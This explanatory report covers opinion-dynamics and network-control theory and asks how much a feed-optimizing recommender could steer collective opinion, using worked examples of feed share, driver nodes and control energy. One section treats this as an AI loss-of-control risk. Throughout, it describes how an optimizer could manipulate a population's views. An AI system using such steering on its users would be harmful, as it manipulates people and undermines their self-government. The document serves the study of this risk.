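# How much control a feed-optimizing system could gain over collective opinion in social networks

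## What it means to steer a population's opinion

A social network such as Facebook, TikTok or X holds far more posts than anyone could read, so a ranking system picks the ones each user sees. Companies usually build these systems to raise a score, such as the number of comments or the minutes people spend watching. A *feed optimizer* is any system that chooses which posts each user sees in order to raise some score. Many posts express views on politics or health, so the choice of posts can influence what users think, and users then influence one another. *Collective opinion* is a summary of where everyone stands on one issue, such as the average view or the side most people take.

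How far a feed optimizer could move collective opinion is a question for opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how people's views change as they hear the views of others. Some of its models date to the 1930s and 1940s. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues, 2020) divides the field into modelling, analysis and control. Control, in the engineering sense used here, means choosing outside inputs that bring a system to a desired state or at least nearer to it, so it can be partial.

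Suppose a city is about to vote on a congestion charge, a daily fee for driving into the centre. Most adults there use one app, whose feed optimizer ranks posts about the charge. Posts in favour draw more comments, so the optimizer ranks them higher, even if nobody at the company cares about the charge. How much more support does the charge have by voting day than it would under a neutral ranking, and is the difference enough to change the result?

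### Opinions as numbers, influence as arrows

To calculate with opinions, we give each one a number from 0 for complete opposition to the charge to 1 for complete support, with 0.5 as the midpoint. Each post gets a number on the same scale according to the stance it takes. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) does the same for the statement that COVID-19 vaccines are safe and effective, but uses a scale from −1 to 1. A shift of 0.2 on that scale equals a shift of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1.

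A single number leaves out a lot about a resident's opinion. A score of 0.5 could describe someone who has never thought about the charge or someone who sees strong reasons on both sides, though well-chosen posts would probably move the first person more easily.

Influence can be represented by arrows between people. An arrow runs from Ben to Ana if Ben's opinion affects Ana's, and its weight shows how much. The *influence matrix* $W$ is a table of these weights with one row per person. The entry $w_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$'s opinion. People can also give weight to their own current opinion. Each row adds up to 1, so a person who gives more weight to one opinion must give less to others.

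In small groups, researchers can measure influence by asking people who influenced them. Ravazzi and colleagues describe an experiment by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen in which four-person groups held a discussion, and each member then divided chips between themselves and the others to show how much each person had influenced them. Researchers can't do this with a million app users. In *Rewiring the Majority*, Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) instead assume that people give equal weight to every account they follow, so someone who follows 200 accounts gives each of them 0.005. This assumption is crude, since most people read a few friends closely and skim the rest, but it gives a usable $W$ from a list of who follows whom.

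### The DeGroot model

The simplest rule for what happens next is averaging. The social psychologist John French proposed an early version and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalised it. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with the weighted average of the opinions they hear:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and the sum runs over everyone in the network. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) gives an example with three people in a line. The middle person weights all three opinions equally, and each person at an end weights their own opinion and the middle person's equally. If they start at 0.9, 0.3 (the middle) and 0.6, their opinions after one round are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.45, and all three eventually agree on about 0.557. The middle person's initial opinion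 has a weight of 3/7 in that result, and the other two have 2/7 each. French called these weights social power.

Under mild conditions, everyone in a DeGroot model ends up agreeing, which real populations rarely do. The psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" for such models to produce groups that keep disagreeing.

A more serious problem than the model's lack of realism is that it can't measure how far a feed could move opinion. Suppose everyone gives a weight of 0.001 to one *zealot*, an account that influences others but never changes its own opinion. If it is the only zealot, the whole population converges on its opinion. The small weight only slows this down, so that the gap between the population and the zealot halves about every 693 rounds. If a feed with a fixed message takes the zealot's place, the model always predicts that the whole population will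 adopt the feed's position, whatever the data.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model with a feed

In the 1990s Friedkin and Johnsen gave people something to hold on to. Each person in their model has a *starting opinion* $s_i$, which they held before any social influence and which keeps pulling them back. *Stubbornness*, $\theta_i$, is the weight from 0 to 1 that person $i$ gives to it. With a feed added, the model is

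$$x_i = \theta_i s_i + \beta_i u_i + (1-\theta_i-\beta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j$$

where $u_i$ is the stance of what the feed shows person $i$, and the *feed weight* $\beta_i$ is how much that person gives to it. Whatever weight remains goes to what people say. To run the model round by round, put last round's opinions on the right and read off the new one on the left. Opinions have settled when another round changes nothing, so that the same numbers satisfy the equation on both sides.

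The feed term comes from treating the recommender as one more user, who listens to nobody and whose opinion is the position of the recommended item. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach. If someone has stubbornness 0.2 and gives this artificial user a quarter of the remaining 0.8, the feed has a weight of 0.2 and other people have 0.6. The paper's recommender shows everyone the same stance at any one time, like a television channel. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) has a separate input for each user and topic, which is closer to a personalised feed and is the reason for the subscript on $u_i$.

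Two people are enough to see the model work. Ana starts at 0.20 on the congestion charge and Ben at 0.60. Both have stubbornness 0.3 and feed weight 0.1. The other 0.6 goes to what people say, and each of them splits it equally between their own current opinion and the other's. The feed shows both of them nothing but complete support, so $u = 1$. Their current opinions average 0.40, which gives for round 1:

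- Ana: 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.40
- Ben: 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.52

| Round | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.520 | 0.460 |
| 2 | 0.436 | 0.556 | 0.496 |
| 3 | 0.458 | 0.578 | 0.518 |
| Settled | 0.490 | 0.610 | 0.550 |

The average rises by 0.06 in the first round, and each later rise is 0.6 times the one before. The total rise approaches 0.15, and more of the same posts can't push it past that.

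The feed raised Ben's opinion by 0.15, even though it moved only from 0.60 to 0.61. When the model runs without the feed, and the feed's weight of 0.1 goes back to conversation, Ana settles at 0.34 and Ben at 0.46, both 0.15 lower than with the feed. In Ben's case, the feed cancelled out Ana's pull in the other direction, so a survey of Ben before and after would have missed nearly all of its effect. Measuring that effect requires a comparison with what would have happened under a different feed, which is much harder to observe.

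Sprenger and colleagues show how to find the limits of such a feed's power by computing the settled opinions with its stance $u$ held at 0 and then at 1. The average settles at 0.30 when $u = 0$ and at 0.55 when $u = 1$, so this feed can put it anywhere in that range. The width of the range, a quarter of the scale, is the *feed share*, the part of a settled opinion that comes from the feed. When everyone has the same $\theta$ and $\beta$, the feed share equals $\beta/(\theta+\beta)$, which here is 0.1/0.4.

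All of this assumes that the feed weight is fixed, but people may change it. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who decide whether to consume what the platform recommends, and finds that they can avoid persuasion by adjusting those decisions. If Ben starts scrolling past posts in favour of the charge, his $\beta$ falls and the range narrows.

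### Stubbornness or susceptibility

Some papers report stubbornness and others report its complement, *susceptibility*, which is $1-\theta$, so anyone who takes a number from this literature has to check which one it measures. The letter λ can mean either. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) uses θ for stubbornness, as the equation above does. The meaning of β also needs checking, because *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) uses it for the weight that users give to their own current opinion.

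| Source | Weight on the starting opinion | Other letters that may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | θ | none |
| Sprenger and colleagues | λ | θ measures the mismatch between item and opinions |
| Proskurnikov and Tempo | 1 − λ | u is the starting opinion, or "prejudice" |
| Ravazzi and colleagues | 1 − λ | none |
| Biondi and colleagues | 1 − λ | θ is the target for the median |
| Lanzetti and colleagues | α | β is the weight on the current opinion |

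Confusing stubbornness with susceptibility can greatly change the calculated feed share. Suppose a paper gives λ = 0.2 and the feed weight is 0.1. If λ is stubbornness, the feed share is 0.1/0.3, or a third. If λ is susceptibility, stubbornness is 0.8 and the feed share is 0.1/0.9, or a ninth.

### Three aims: every opinion, the average, the majority

"Controlling public opinion" can mean setting every person's opinion, moving the average, or flipping the majority. Someone who could do the first could also do the other two, but someone who could move the average or flip the majority might have little power to set each person's opinion.

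Setting every opinion means choosing a target for each person and hitting all the targets at once. Suppose the targets are 0.60 for Ana and 0.40 for Ben. Their average, 0.50, is within the feed's range, but the equation gives $u = 2.4$ for Ana and $u = -0.8$ for Ben. Ana would need posts more favourable than complete support, and Ben would need posts more hostile than complete opposition, which is impossible. Showing Ana only support and Ben only opposition gets them to 0.415 and 0.435, so Ana's opinion is still below Ben's. Counts of *driver nodes*, the people who must each receive their own outside signal if the whole network is to be fully controlled, apply to this aim, but they assume no limit on the strength of the signals.

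Moving the average is much easier. Showing both people posts with a stance of 0.8 brings the average to exactly 0.50, and it doesn't matter which of the two changes their opinion.

The average opinion can also stay the same while individual opinions change a lot. Lanzetti and colleagues analyze a case where starting opinions and recommendations follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ, and each user keeps getting the first recommendation they received. As the weight on starting opinions approaches zero, the final distribution of opinions approaches the original one, yet the expected squared change in each user's opinion approaches 2σ², a typical change of about 1.4σ. Unchanged poll results are therefore poor evidence that a feed has left individual opinions alone, though for a referendum the overall result may be what matters.

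Flipping the majority depends on where people stand relative to the halfway line. Picture two panels of five residents:

- Panel A: 0.15, 0.25, 0.48, 0.55, 0.67
- Panel B: 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.90, 0.90

Panels A and B both have an average opinion of 0.42, and both oppose the charge by three to two. In panel A, moving one person from 0.48 to 0.51 flips the result, while the average rises by only 0.006. In panel B, raising everyone's opinion by 0.10 lifts the average to 0.52, but the charge still loses three to two. For this reason, Wang and colleagues, like Biondi and colleagues, represent the outcome of a vote by the *median*, the opinion of the person in the middle when everyone lines up in order of opinion.

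Biondi and colleagues study a platform that moves the median by recommending new accounts to follow. This changes $W$ but not users' stubbornness or starting opinions. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of new links is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is sure to find it in reasonable time on every large network. The problem remains NP-hard even when all starting opinions are 0 or 1 and everyone is equally susceptible.

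The difficulty of finding the smallest set of links to add offers little protection against manipulation, because a manipulator doesn't need the smallest set. In simulations on real networks, the paper's approximate methods reversed the majority by adding at most 27% to the original number of links. On a network of political blogs, about 11% was enough, while none of the tested methods that act on individuals reached the target. The number of links needed is a better protection. Someone who follows 200 accounts would have to follow 54 more for a 27% increase, and the simulations assume that users accept every suggestion.

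When a vote is close, flipping the majority can be easier than visibly shifting the average opinion, but when it is lopsided, even a feed that moves the average considerably may be unable to flip the majority.

### Why people concerned with AI risk ask

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, humanity could lose some control without any AI seizing it. They argue that humanity's largest goals emerge as billions of people debate, persuade and imitate one another and ideas compete for attention, and that no parliament sets these goals. For most of history, ideas competed through conversation, the press and slow-moving institutions. Recommender systems now filter which ideas reach people, and many of them select for engagement rather than for truth or what people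 would endorse on reflection. A modest bias in this filter, compounded across a population over many months, could change what people collectively want.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a small bias compounds. Ana and Ben's average rose by 0.15 and stopped, because their starting opinions kept pulling them back. A small bias can build up over years only if the starting opinions themselves move. Wang and colleagues study a model in which people hold a series of discussions, and the opinions they settle on in one become their starting opinions for the next. If Ana and Ben do this with the same feed throughout, their average goes from 0.40 to 0.55, then 0.66, then 0.75. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether people's starting opinions change in this way, and how quickly.

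According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI-generated content changes people's beliefs in experiments, but that there is little evidence so far of it manipulating people at scale. That finding concerns content that AI writes, whereas a feed optimizer can shift opinion just by choosing who sees posts that people wrote.

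### The steps of an estimate

For the congestion charge, or any other issue, an estimate goes in this order:

1. Count the driver nodes, to learn what full control of every opinion would require.
2. Calculate the *control energy*, the total squared size of the signals needed. Ana's impossible 2.4 is a small example of why the count alone misleads.
3. Work out the feed share, and from it how far the average could move.
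4. Check for thresholds and tipping points, where people switch sides abruptly and an averaging model no longer applies.
5. Identify what the feed can actually change, and which opinions, if any, its score rewards it for promoting.
6. Find measured values of stubbornness, and see how well the models predict real people.
7. Compare the result with field experiments on real feeds.
8. Combine the evidence into a range, with separate answers for the average and for the majority.

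## Counting the people who must be controlled directly

The most demanding aim is to set every resident's opinion to a chosen value. Engineers call a system *controllable* if outside signals can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. For a population, the state is the full list of opinions. A controller who sends signals to only some residents has to rely on conversation to change the opinions of the rest. The driver count is the smallest number of separate signals that can make the population controllable.

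### Kalman's rank condition

The engineer Rudolf Kalman published the standard test in the 1960s. To apply it, we write the Friedkin-Johnsen model with a feed as

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t) + d$$

The matrix $A$ contains the weights that people give to current opinions, including their own, after these are reduced by stubbornness and the feed. $B$ records who receives each signal and how much weight they give it, and $d$ contains the influence of the starting opinions. *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks* (2026) uses this form, with $A = (I-\Theta)W$, where $\Theta$ contains each person's stubbornness. Because $d$ is constant, it shifts every outcome by a known amount and doesn't affect whether the signals can move opinions to every possible state.

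A signal first moves the people who receive it, which is what $B$ describes. One round later its effect has spread to the people who listen to them, which gives $AB$, and a round after that it gives $A^2B$. A system of $N$ people is controllable if and only if the table

$$C = [\,B,\; AB,\; A^2B,\; \dots,\; A^{N-1}B\,]$$

has rank $N$. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the signals can push the list of opinions.

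Ana and Ben each give 0.1 to the feed, 0.3 to their own current opinion and 0.3 to the other's. If the feed shows them both the same posts, then

$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 0.1 & 0.06 \\ 0.1 & 0.06 \end{bmatrix}$$

The second column is 0.6 times the first, so the rank is 1. The feed can only push Ana and Ben up or down together, which is why Ben was exactly 0.12 above Ana in every round after the start.

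Now suppose the feed keeps Ben's posts fixed and varies only Ana's:

$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 0.1 & 0.03 \\ 0 & 0.03 \end{bmatrix}$$

The rank is 2, so Ana is the only driver needed. The posts in one round steer Ben through her, and those in the next set her own opinion.

Control in Kalman's sense is weaker than the word suggests. A system can pass his test even if opinions leave the target one round after reaching it, although reaching it on the day may be enough for a vote. A system can also pass if the signals it needs lie far outside the scale from 0 to 1.

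### From weights to wiring

Kalman's test requires knowing every weight in the network, and nobody has those for a million app users. Finding the smallest set of drivers is even harder, because a direct search has to test every possible set, and there are more than a billion sets for just 30 people. Such work had covered a few dozen nodes at most before *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) presented a shortcut.

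The shortcut builds on *structural controllability*, which the control theorist Ching-Tai Lin introduced in the 1970s. It requires only a list of who listens to whom. A weight is fixed at zero where there is no link and can take any value where there is one. A network is structurally controllable if at least one choice of the free weights passes Kalman's test. Lin recognized that almost every other choice then passes too. *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, a review by Liu and Barabási (2016), explains that the exceptions depend on exact coincidences among the weights. A slight change to one weight removes such a coincidence.

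Ana and Ben's shared feed is one of these coincidences. It fails the test only because the weights they give to current opinions add up to 0.6 for both of them. If Ben were a little less stubborn than Ana, the same feed would pass.

### Drivers as the people left unmatched

Liu, Slotine and Barabási proved that the driver count depends on a *matching*, a set of links in which no two start at the same person and no two end at the same person. A person is matched if a link in the set ends at them. A maximum matching has as many links as possible, and the people it leaves unmatched are the drivers. If it has $|M^*|$ links, the number of drivers is

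$$N_D = \max(N - |M^*|,\; 1)$$

A person can pass on only one independent stream of influence. If two people listen only to the same source, their opinions respond in step, and no signal to that source can steer them separately. A maximum matching gives as many people as possible a source that nobody else is using. Anyone left without a source needs to be controlled directly by a signal from outside the network. A computer can find a maximum matching quickly, even for networks with hundreds of thousands of links.

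In a small star network, Hana is the hub. Ivo, Jo and Kim listen only to her, and she listens to all three. Nobody gives any weight to their own current opinion. Each of the six links either starts or ends at Hana. A matching can contain only one link that starts at her and one that ends at her, so the largest matching has two links, for example Hana to Ivo and Jo to Hana. Ivo and Hana are then matched, and Jo and Kim are the drivers.

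Other maximum matchings give a different pair of drivers, always two of the three outer people. Hana is never a driver, because every maximum matching includes a link that ends at her. With signals to Jo and Kim, a controller sets their opinions directly, then moves Hana through them and Ivo through Hana. With signals to Hana alone, a controller couldn't choose Ivo's and Jo's opinions separately. If Ivo gives her a weight of 0.6 and Jo gives her 0.3, anything that moves Ivo by 0.06 through Hana also moves Jo by 0.03.

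A two-way star of $N$ people needs $N-2$ drivers. If the hub talks but never listens, the star needs $N-1$, including the hub. A broadcaster in two-way conversation with a million listeners would therefore form a network that needs 999,999 drivers, all of them listeners, even though the broadcaster may be the best single person through whom to move the average.

The same pattern appears in larger networks. Liu and colleagues sorted the nodes of simulated networks into thirds by number of links and found that drivers were most common in the third with the fewest. In the real networks they examined, drivers had about as many links as the average node, or fewer. A driver count is therefore a poor guide to who is influential.

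### Driver fractions in real networks

Liu and colleagues calculated the fraction of nodes that are drivers in 37 real networks, some of them social. Slashdot is a technology news site, Epinions was a site for consumer reviews, and WikiVote records votes among Wikipedia editors. The last column is the number of drivers, which is the fraction multiplied by the size of the network.

| Network | People or accounts | Driver fraction | Drivers |
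|---|---|---|---|
| Four networks within small organisations | 34 to 77 | 0.013 to 0.043 | 1 or 2 |
| Slashdot | 82,168 | 0.045 | about 3,700 |
| Prison inmates | 67 | 0.134 | 9 |
| College students | 32 | 0.188 | 6 |
| Mobile phone calls | 36,595 | 0.204 | about 7,500 |
| Political blogs | 1,224 | 0.356 | about 440 |
| Epinions | 75,888 | 0.549 | about 41,700 |
| WikiVote | 7,115 | 0.666 | about 4,700 |

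Several social networks had some of the lowest fractions of people who must be controlled directly in the collection, although Liu and colleagues had thought such networks might be among the hardest to control. This suggested to them that a few individuals could in principle control the whole system. But most of those low fractions come from groups of 34 to 77 people in which nearly everyone has many links. In a group of 34, a fraction of 0.029 is one person, the lowest possible count. In the large online networks, the fraction ranges from one user in 22 to two in three, which is many more than a few individuals.

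#### Why the fractions differ so much

Networks with more links usually need fewer drivers. If links fall at random, the driver fraction is approximately

$$n_D \approx e^{-k/2}$$

where $k$ is the mean degree, the average number of links per person, counting links in and links out. The approximation works best when $k$ is large. Suppose a million residents follow five accounts each on average and links fall at random. Then $k = 10$ and about 6,700 of them are drivers. If they follow ten accounts each, the number drops to about 45, and at fourteen or more a single driver is enough.

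Real networks need far more drivers than the formula predicts. Slashdot, with a mean degree of 23, needs 3,700 drivers, while the formula gives about one. Epinions needs 41,700, while the formula gives about 90. Most of the gap arises because some nodes have many more links than others. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the links of each network but kept the number into and out of every node, the driver count usually stayed close to the original. When they shuffled the links without that restriction, the count often fell by orders of magnitude.

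One driver can be enough in a network where everyone has the same number of links in and out. Many real networks are closer to a power law, in which the share of people with $k$ links falls roughly as $k^{-\gamma}$, so a few people have very many links and most have few. With $\gamma = 3$, the share of people who must be drivers is approximately $e^{-\langle k \rangle/4}$, where $\langle k \rangle$ is the mean degree. The city with a mean degree of 10 would then need about 82,000 drivers, twelve times as many as before. As $\gamma$ approaches 2, almost everyone becomes a driver.

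Poorly connected people affect the number of drivers, the people who must be controlled directly, more than hubs do. Menichetti, Dall'Asta and Bianconi (2014) showed in *Network Controllability Is Determined by the Density of Low In-Degree...* that the number of drivers in a random network depends on how many nodes have zero, one or two links in or out. If everyone has at least three of each, the fraction of people who must be drivers is practically zero, however large the hubs are.

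A network has at least as many drivers as users with no followers. Suppose that 600 of an app's 1,000 users have none. Each link in a matching must start at a different person who has a follower, so the matching has at most 400 links, which leaves at least 600 drivers. This is probably why WikiVote's fraction is so high, since most editors who vote are never candidates. It also means a platform can change the number of drivers by suggesting accounts to follow. In one simulated network of 10,000 nodes, Menichetti and colleagues halved the number of drivers by adding 12% more links to the nodes with the fewest.

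#### Communities and echo chambers

*Effect of correlations on network controllability* (Pósfai, Liu and colleagues, 2012) found that neither clustering nor modularity had a systematic effect on the number of drivers in simulated networks of 10,000 nodes. Clustering is the tendency of a person's contacts to be linked to one another, and modularity is the extent to which a network divides into communities. Both describe the tightly knit communities that people associate with echo chambers.

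*Topology Effects on Sparse Control of Complex Networks with Laplacian Dynamics*, by contrast, reports that the number of drivers rises with modularity once modularity passes about 0.5, reaching up to 35% of nodes. Pósfai and colleagues kept each node's degree (its number of links) fixed as they rewired the network, so their result is the better guide to the effect of communities when degrees stay the same. Communities may still be associated with more drivers when they occur alongside uneven degrees.

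Pósfai and colleagues found one feature besides degree that matters a good deal. Fewer drivers are needed when the followers of popular accounts also follow many other accounts. A popular account can be the matched source for only one of its followers. The rest need another source, which is easy to find if they follow many accounts and impossible to find if they follow only that one.

Arrangements like this can make a large difference. Slashdot's degrees alone predict a driver fraction of 0.278, or about 22,800 people, but the true fraction is 0.045. *Diversity of structural controllability of complex networks with given degree sequence* (2019) likewise shows that networks with identical degrees can have different driver counts. A count based on degrees is accurate only to within an order of magnitude, and sometimes slightly worse.

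### Whether one signal is enough

All these fractions depend on an assumption about what a node does when nothing influences it. In Liu and colleagues' model, such a node keeps its current value forever unless the data include a link from the node to itself. In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) objected that most real systems don't behave this way. For example, a neuron without input returns to its resting activity, and molecules in a cell break down.

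Mathematically, this kind of behaviour is a link from a node to itself. These links can be part of a matching, so if every node has one, the links together match every node. The driver count is then 1, whatever the network's degrees.

Cowan and colleagues also gave a proof that doesn't use matchings. In it, everybody receives the same signal, all the links between people are set to zero, and each person returns to their baseline at a different speed. The signal can then move people's opinions apart, because its effect fades sooner in some people than in others. Since this choice of weights passes Kalman's test, almost every choice does, including those in which people influence one another.

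Even a single signal has to go to enough people for its influence to reach everyone else. That could be a large group if many people in the network listen to nobody.

Cowan and colleagues didn't believe that anyone could control a real network with a single signal. They called the conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical for real-world networks" and used it to argue that structural controllability was the wrong tool. They thought it mattered more whether a system is almost uncontrollable, meaning that it meets the formal condition for controllability but is nearly impossible to steer.

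*Individual dynamics induces symmetry in network controllability* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2014) is a reply co-written by Liu and Slotine, who also co-wrote the 2011 paper. It points out that structural controllability treats every self-link as an independent number, although many nodes may behave alike. If all the self-links have the same weight $w$, the driver count is the same as it would be without them. This is because adding the self-links changes $AB$ in Kalman's table to $AB + wB$, and since $B$ is already in the table, the extra term adds no new direction.

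The number of drivers falls when self-links vary in weight. With two types of node, it is lowest when both are equally common. It tends to fall further as the number of types grows, and if every node is different, one driver is enough. In the star, if Ivo, Jo and Kim all give the same weight to their own current opinions, two drivers are still needed. If their weights all differ, signals to Hana alone are enough, although the original matching never selected her.

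#### Which case people resemble

People differ in stubbornness, which seems to put them in the varied case, but stubbornness isn't itself a self-link. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the pull of the starting opinion is part of the constant $d$, which has no effect on controllability. Stubbornness enters $A$ only by shrinking the weight that a person gives to current opinions. With a feed, the self-link of person $i$ is

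$$a_{ii} = (1-\theta_i-\beta_i)\,w_{ii}$$

If people give no weight to their own current opinions, then $w_{ii} = 0$ and every self-link is zero, however much stubbornness varies, so the count from the matching still holds. If people do give weight to their current opinions, as seems likely, differences in stubbornness make the self-links differ. Real people then belong to the varied case, where formally one signal is enough.

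Ana and Ben show how little that answer is worth. Lower Ben's stubbornness from 0.3 to 0.2, and let him split the extra 0.1 equally between his own current opinion and Ana's. A feed that shows both of them the same posts now gives

$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 0.1 & 0.06 \\ 0.1 & 0.07 \end{bmatrix}$$

This has rank 2, so in theory the feed can move Ana and Ben to any pair of opinions. Suppose the target is again 0.60 for Ana and 0.40 for Ben, and they start at 0.20 and 0.60. To get them there in two rounds, the feed would have to show posts with a stance of −29.5 and then 21, but real posts have stances between 0 and 1. Even if posts that extreme existed, Ben would be back above Ana by 0.11 in the next round, whatever the feed showed.

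Because their stubbornness differs by 0.1, a feed that shows both people the same posts now passes Kalman's test, but reaching the target would take posts that nobody could write. Control energy, the subject of the next section, measures how strong the posts must be, and it is closer to what Cowan and colleagues wanted people to study.

### Reaching only a few people at a time

So far the same people have received signals in every round. A political candidate who visits one district a day reaches a few people at a time, but not always the same ones. *Controllability of Network Opinion in Erdős-Rényi Graphs Using Sparse Control Inputs* (Joseph, Nettasinghe and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of manipulator. Opinions in the model follow DeGroot averaging, and the manipulator can add any amount to the opinions of the people they reach.

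Even a manipulator that moves from person to person, and can eventually reach everyone, must be able to reach at least $N$ minus the rank of $A$ people in a single round. In the star, $A$ has rank 2, so the manipulator has to reach two of the four people at once, the same number as the driver count. Ivo, Jo and Kim listen only to Hana, so each round of conversation erases any differences the manipulator has created among them. Only signals in the final round can separate them, and one signal can't set three people's opinions independently.

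Joseph and colleagues proved that the chance of fully controlling a random network approaches 100% as the network grows, even if the manipulator reaches only a small part of it in each round. They also simulated 1,000 networks for each setting. When any two people had a 20% chance of being linked, full control was almost always possible once there were more than about 30 people, each with around six neighbours. A manipulator who could pick anyone did better than one with a quota for each region or one who had to pick people in clusters.

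Applying this trend to a real platform would be a mistake. In simulated power-law networks the trend was the opposite, with the chance of full control falling as the network grew. The power-law result is probably the better guide, because follower networks tend to have large hubs and many poorly connected users. The model also leaves out starting opinions and puts no limit on how far a signal can shift someone's opinion, so its probabilities measure how likely control is to be possible in principle.

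### What the count is worth for a feed

A personalised feed sends every user a separate signal, so it doesn't have to choose whom to reach. If every user gives that signal some weight, $B$ alone has rank $N$, and Kalman's condition is met even before users influence one another. Joseph and colleagues prove that opinion in their model is also always controllable if the manipulator can reach everybody at once.

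The large differences between driver fractions therefore don't affect such a feed. It would pass the test on WikiVote, with its 4,700 drivers, as easily as on Slashdot. The driver count is no evidence of how vulnerable a population is to a feed optimizer. The limits on the feed are how much weight people give it and how extreme its posts can be, and neither affects the count.

The count is more useful when the feed doesn't reach everyone. Suppose two residents don't use the app and get all their views on the congestion charge from Ana. The feed can influence both of them through her, but it can't choose their opinions separately. If a tenth of the city is off the app, a matching shows whether there are enough separate routes to those people through the users they listen to.

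It also applies to an outsider with limited access. The matching requires separate signals to 41,700 people on Epinions, so a group that can send them to only 500 can't set every opinion there unless differences in self-dynamics lower the requirement enough.

Zealots are a different problem, because no signal can move them. A matching would list a zealot as a driver, on the assumption that a signal would work. A single zealot who doesn't already hold the target opinion makes it impossible to control every opinion, although that one person may hardly affect the outcome of a vote.

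Cremonini and Casamassima (2018), in *Controllability of Social Networks and the Strategic Use of Random Information*, argue that structural controllability is neither always necessary nor sufficient for real social networks. It is often unnecessary because the aim is usually to turn a population away from one course and towards a better one, rather than to set each person's opinion. It can be insufficient because a controller may lack access to the right people or a suitable signal to send them, and because people who notice an attempt to control them may resist it.

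A campaigner who only wants to raise average support for the congestion charge needs just one signal, if the people who receive it give it some weight. In the star, signals to Hana alone would move the average, even though they could never set Ivo's, Jo's and Kim's opinions separately.

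## Calculating how much effort control takes

A population that passes Kalman's test may still be too costly to steer, and *control energy* measures that cost. It is the sum of the squares of every signal sent to every recipient in every round:

$$E = \sum_t \sum_i u_i(t)^2$$

Because each signal is squared, one strong signal takes more effort than many weak ones with the same total. A single signal of 10 takes 100 units of effort, while ten signals of 1 take 10. The stances of −29.5 and 21 that would have set Ana at 0.60 and Ben at 0.40 take about 1,311 units together, compared with 2 for two rounds of complete support.

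### A chain of ten people

*Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) uses a chain of any length to show that a network can be controllable in theory but not in practice. In a similar chain of ten residents, the first adopts whatever signal a campaigner sends. Each resident after the first gives half their weight to the person before them and half to a starting opinion of 0, which means complete opposition to the congestion charge. This chain passes Kalman's test for controllability with the first resident as its only driver.

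Suppose the campaigner keeps sending a signal of 1. The first person settles at 1, the next at 1/2, the next at 1/4, and so on down to the tenth at 1/512, or about 0.002. The ten opinions add up to almost 2, so the average rises from 0 to about 0.2.

Keeping the signal at 1 for ten rounds, long enough for it to reach everyone, takes an effort of 10. Moving the tenth person's opinion by 0.2 takes a signal of 102.4 and an effort of about 10,500. As it passed down the chain, this signal would put the first person's opinion at 102.4 and the second person's at 51.2, even though the opinion scale stops at 1. Bringing the tenth person to complete support takes a signal of 512 and an effort of 262,144.

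So a campaigner can sometimes move the average opinion without being able to move every individual's. The people near the campaigner change their opinions a lot, which raises the average even if the people at the far end hardly change theirs. Getting the tenth person to hold a particular opinion is harder, because any influence that reaches that person has been halved nine times.

The effort in this example depends mostly on how stubborn people are. If each person gave a weight of only 0.1 to their starting opinion and 0.9 to the person before them, the same signal of 1 would move the tenth person by 0.39. Bringing that person to complete support would then take an effort of 6.7.

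### The Gramian and the worst case

In a chain we can follow the signal by hand, but most networks have loops, and one signal reaches the same person by many routes. The *controllability Gramian* adds all of these up. It is Kalman's table $C$ multiplied by its own transpose:

$$G = CC^\top = BB^\top + ABB^\top A^\top + A^2BB^\top (A^\top)^2 + \dots$$

with one term for each round available. Many papers call it $W$, which in this report's notation is the influence matrix. If $d$ is the list of gaps between the target opinions and the opinions people would hold if every signal were 0, the least energy that reaches the target is

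$$E_{\min} = d^\top G^{-1} d$$

For the chain, the diagonal entries of $G$ are 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on down to 1/262,144, and all other entries are zero. Moving one person's opinion by $d$ while leaving the rest at 0 takes effort equal to $d^2$ divided by that person's diagonal entry.

In most networks people's opinions move together, so $G$ also has entries off the diagonal. It still has $N$ *eigenvectors*, which here are patterns of opinion change at right angles to one another, each with its own *eigenvalue* λ. Moving the population along one of these patterns takes effort 1/λ if the change has length 1, meaning that the squares of everyone's changes add up to 1. Any other change of length 1 is a mixture of these patterns, and the effort it takes is a weighted average of theirs. That average can't exceed the largest of them, so the most effort any change of length 1 can take is 1 divided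 by the smallest eigenvalue.

Ana and Ben show how far apart the best and worst cases can be. When Ben's stubbornness was 0.2, Ana's was 0.3 and the feed showed both of them the same posts for two rounds,

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} 0.0136 & 0.0142 \\ 0.0142 & 0.0149 \end{bmatrix}$$

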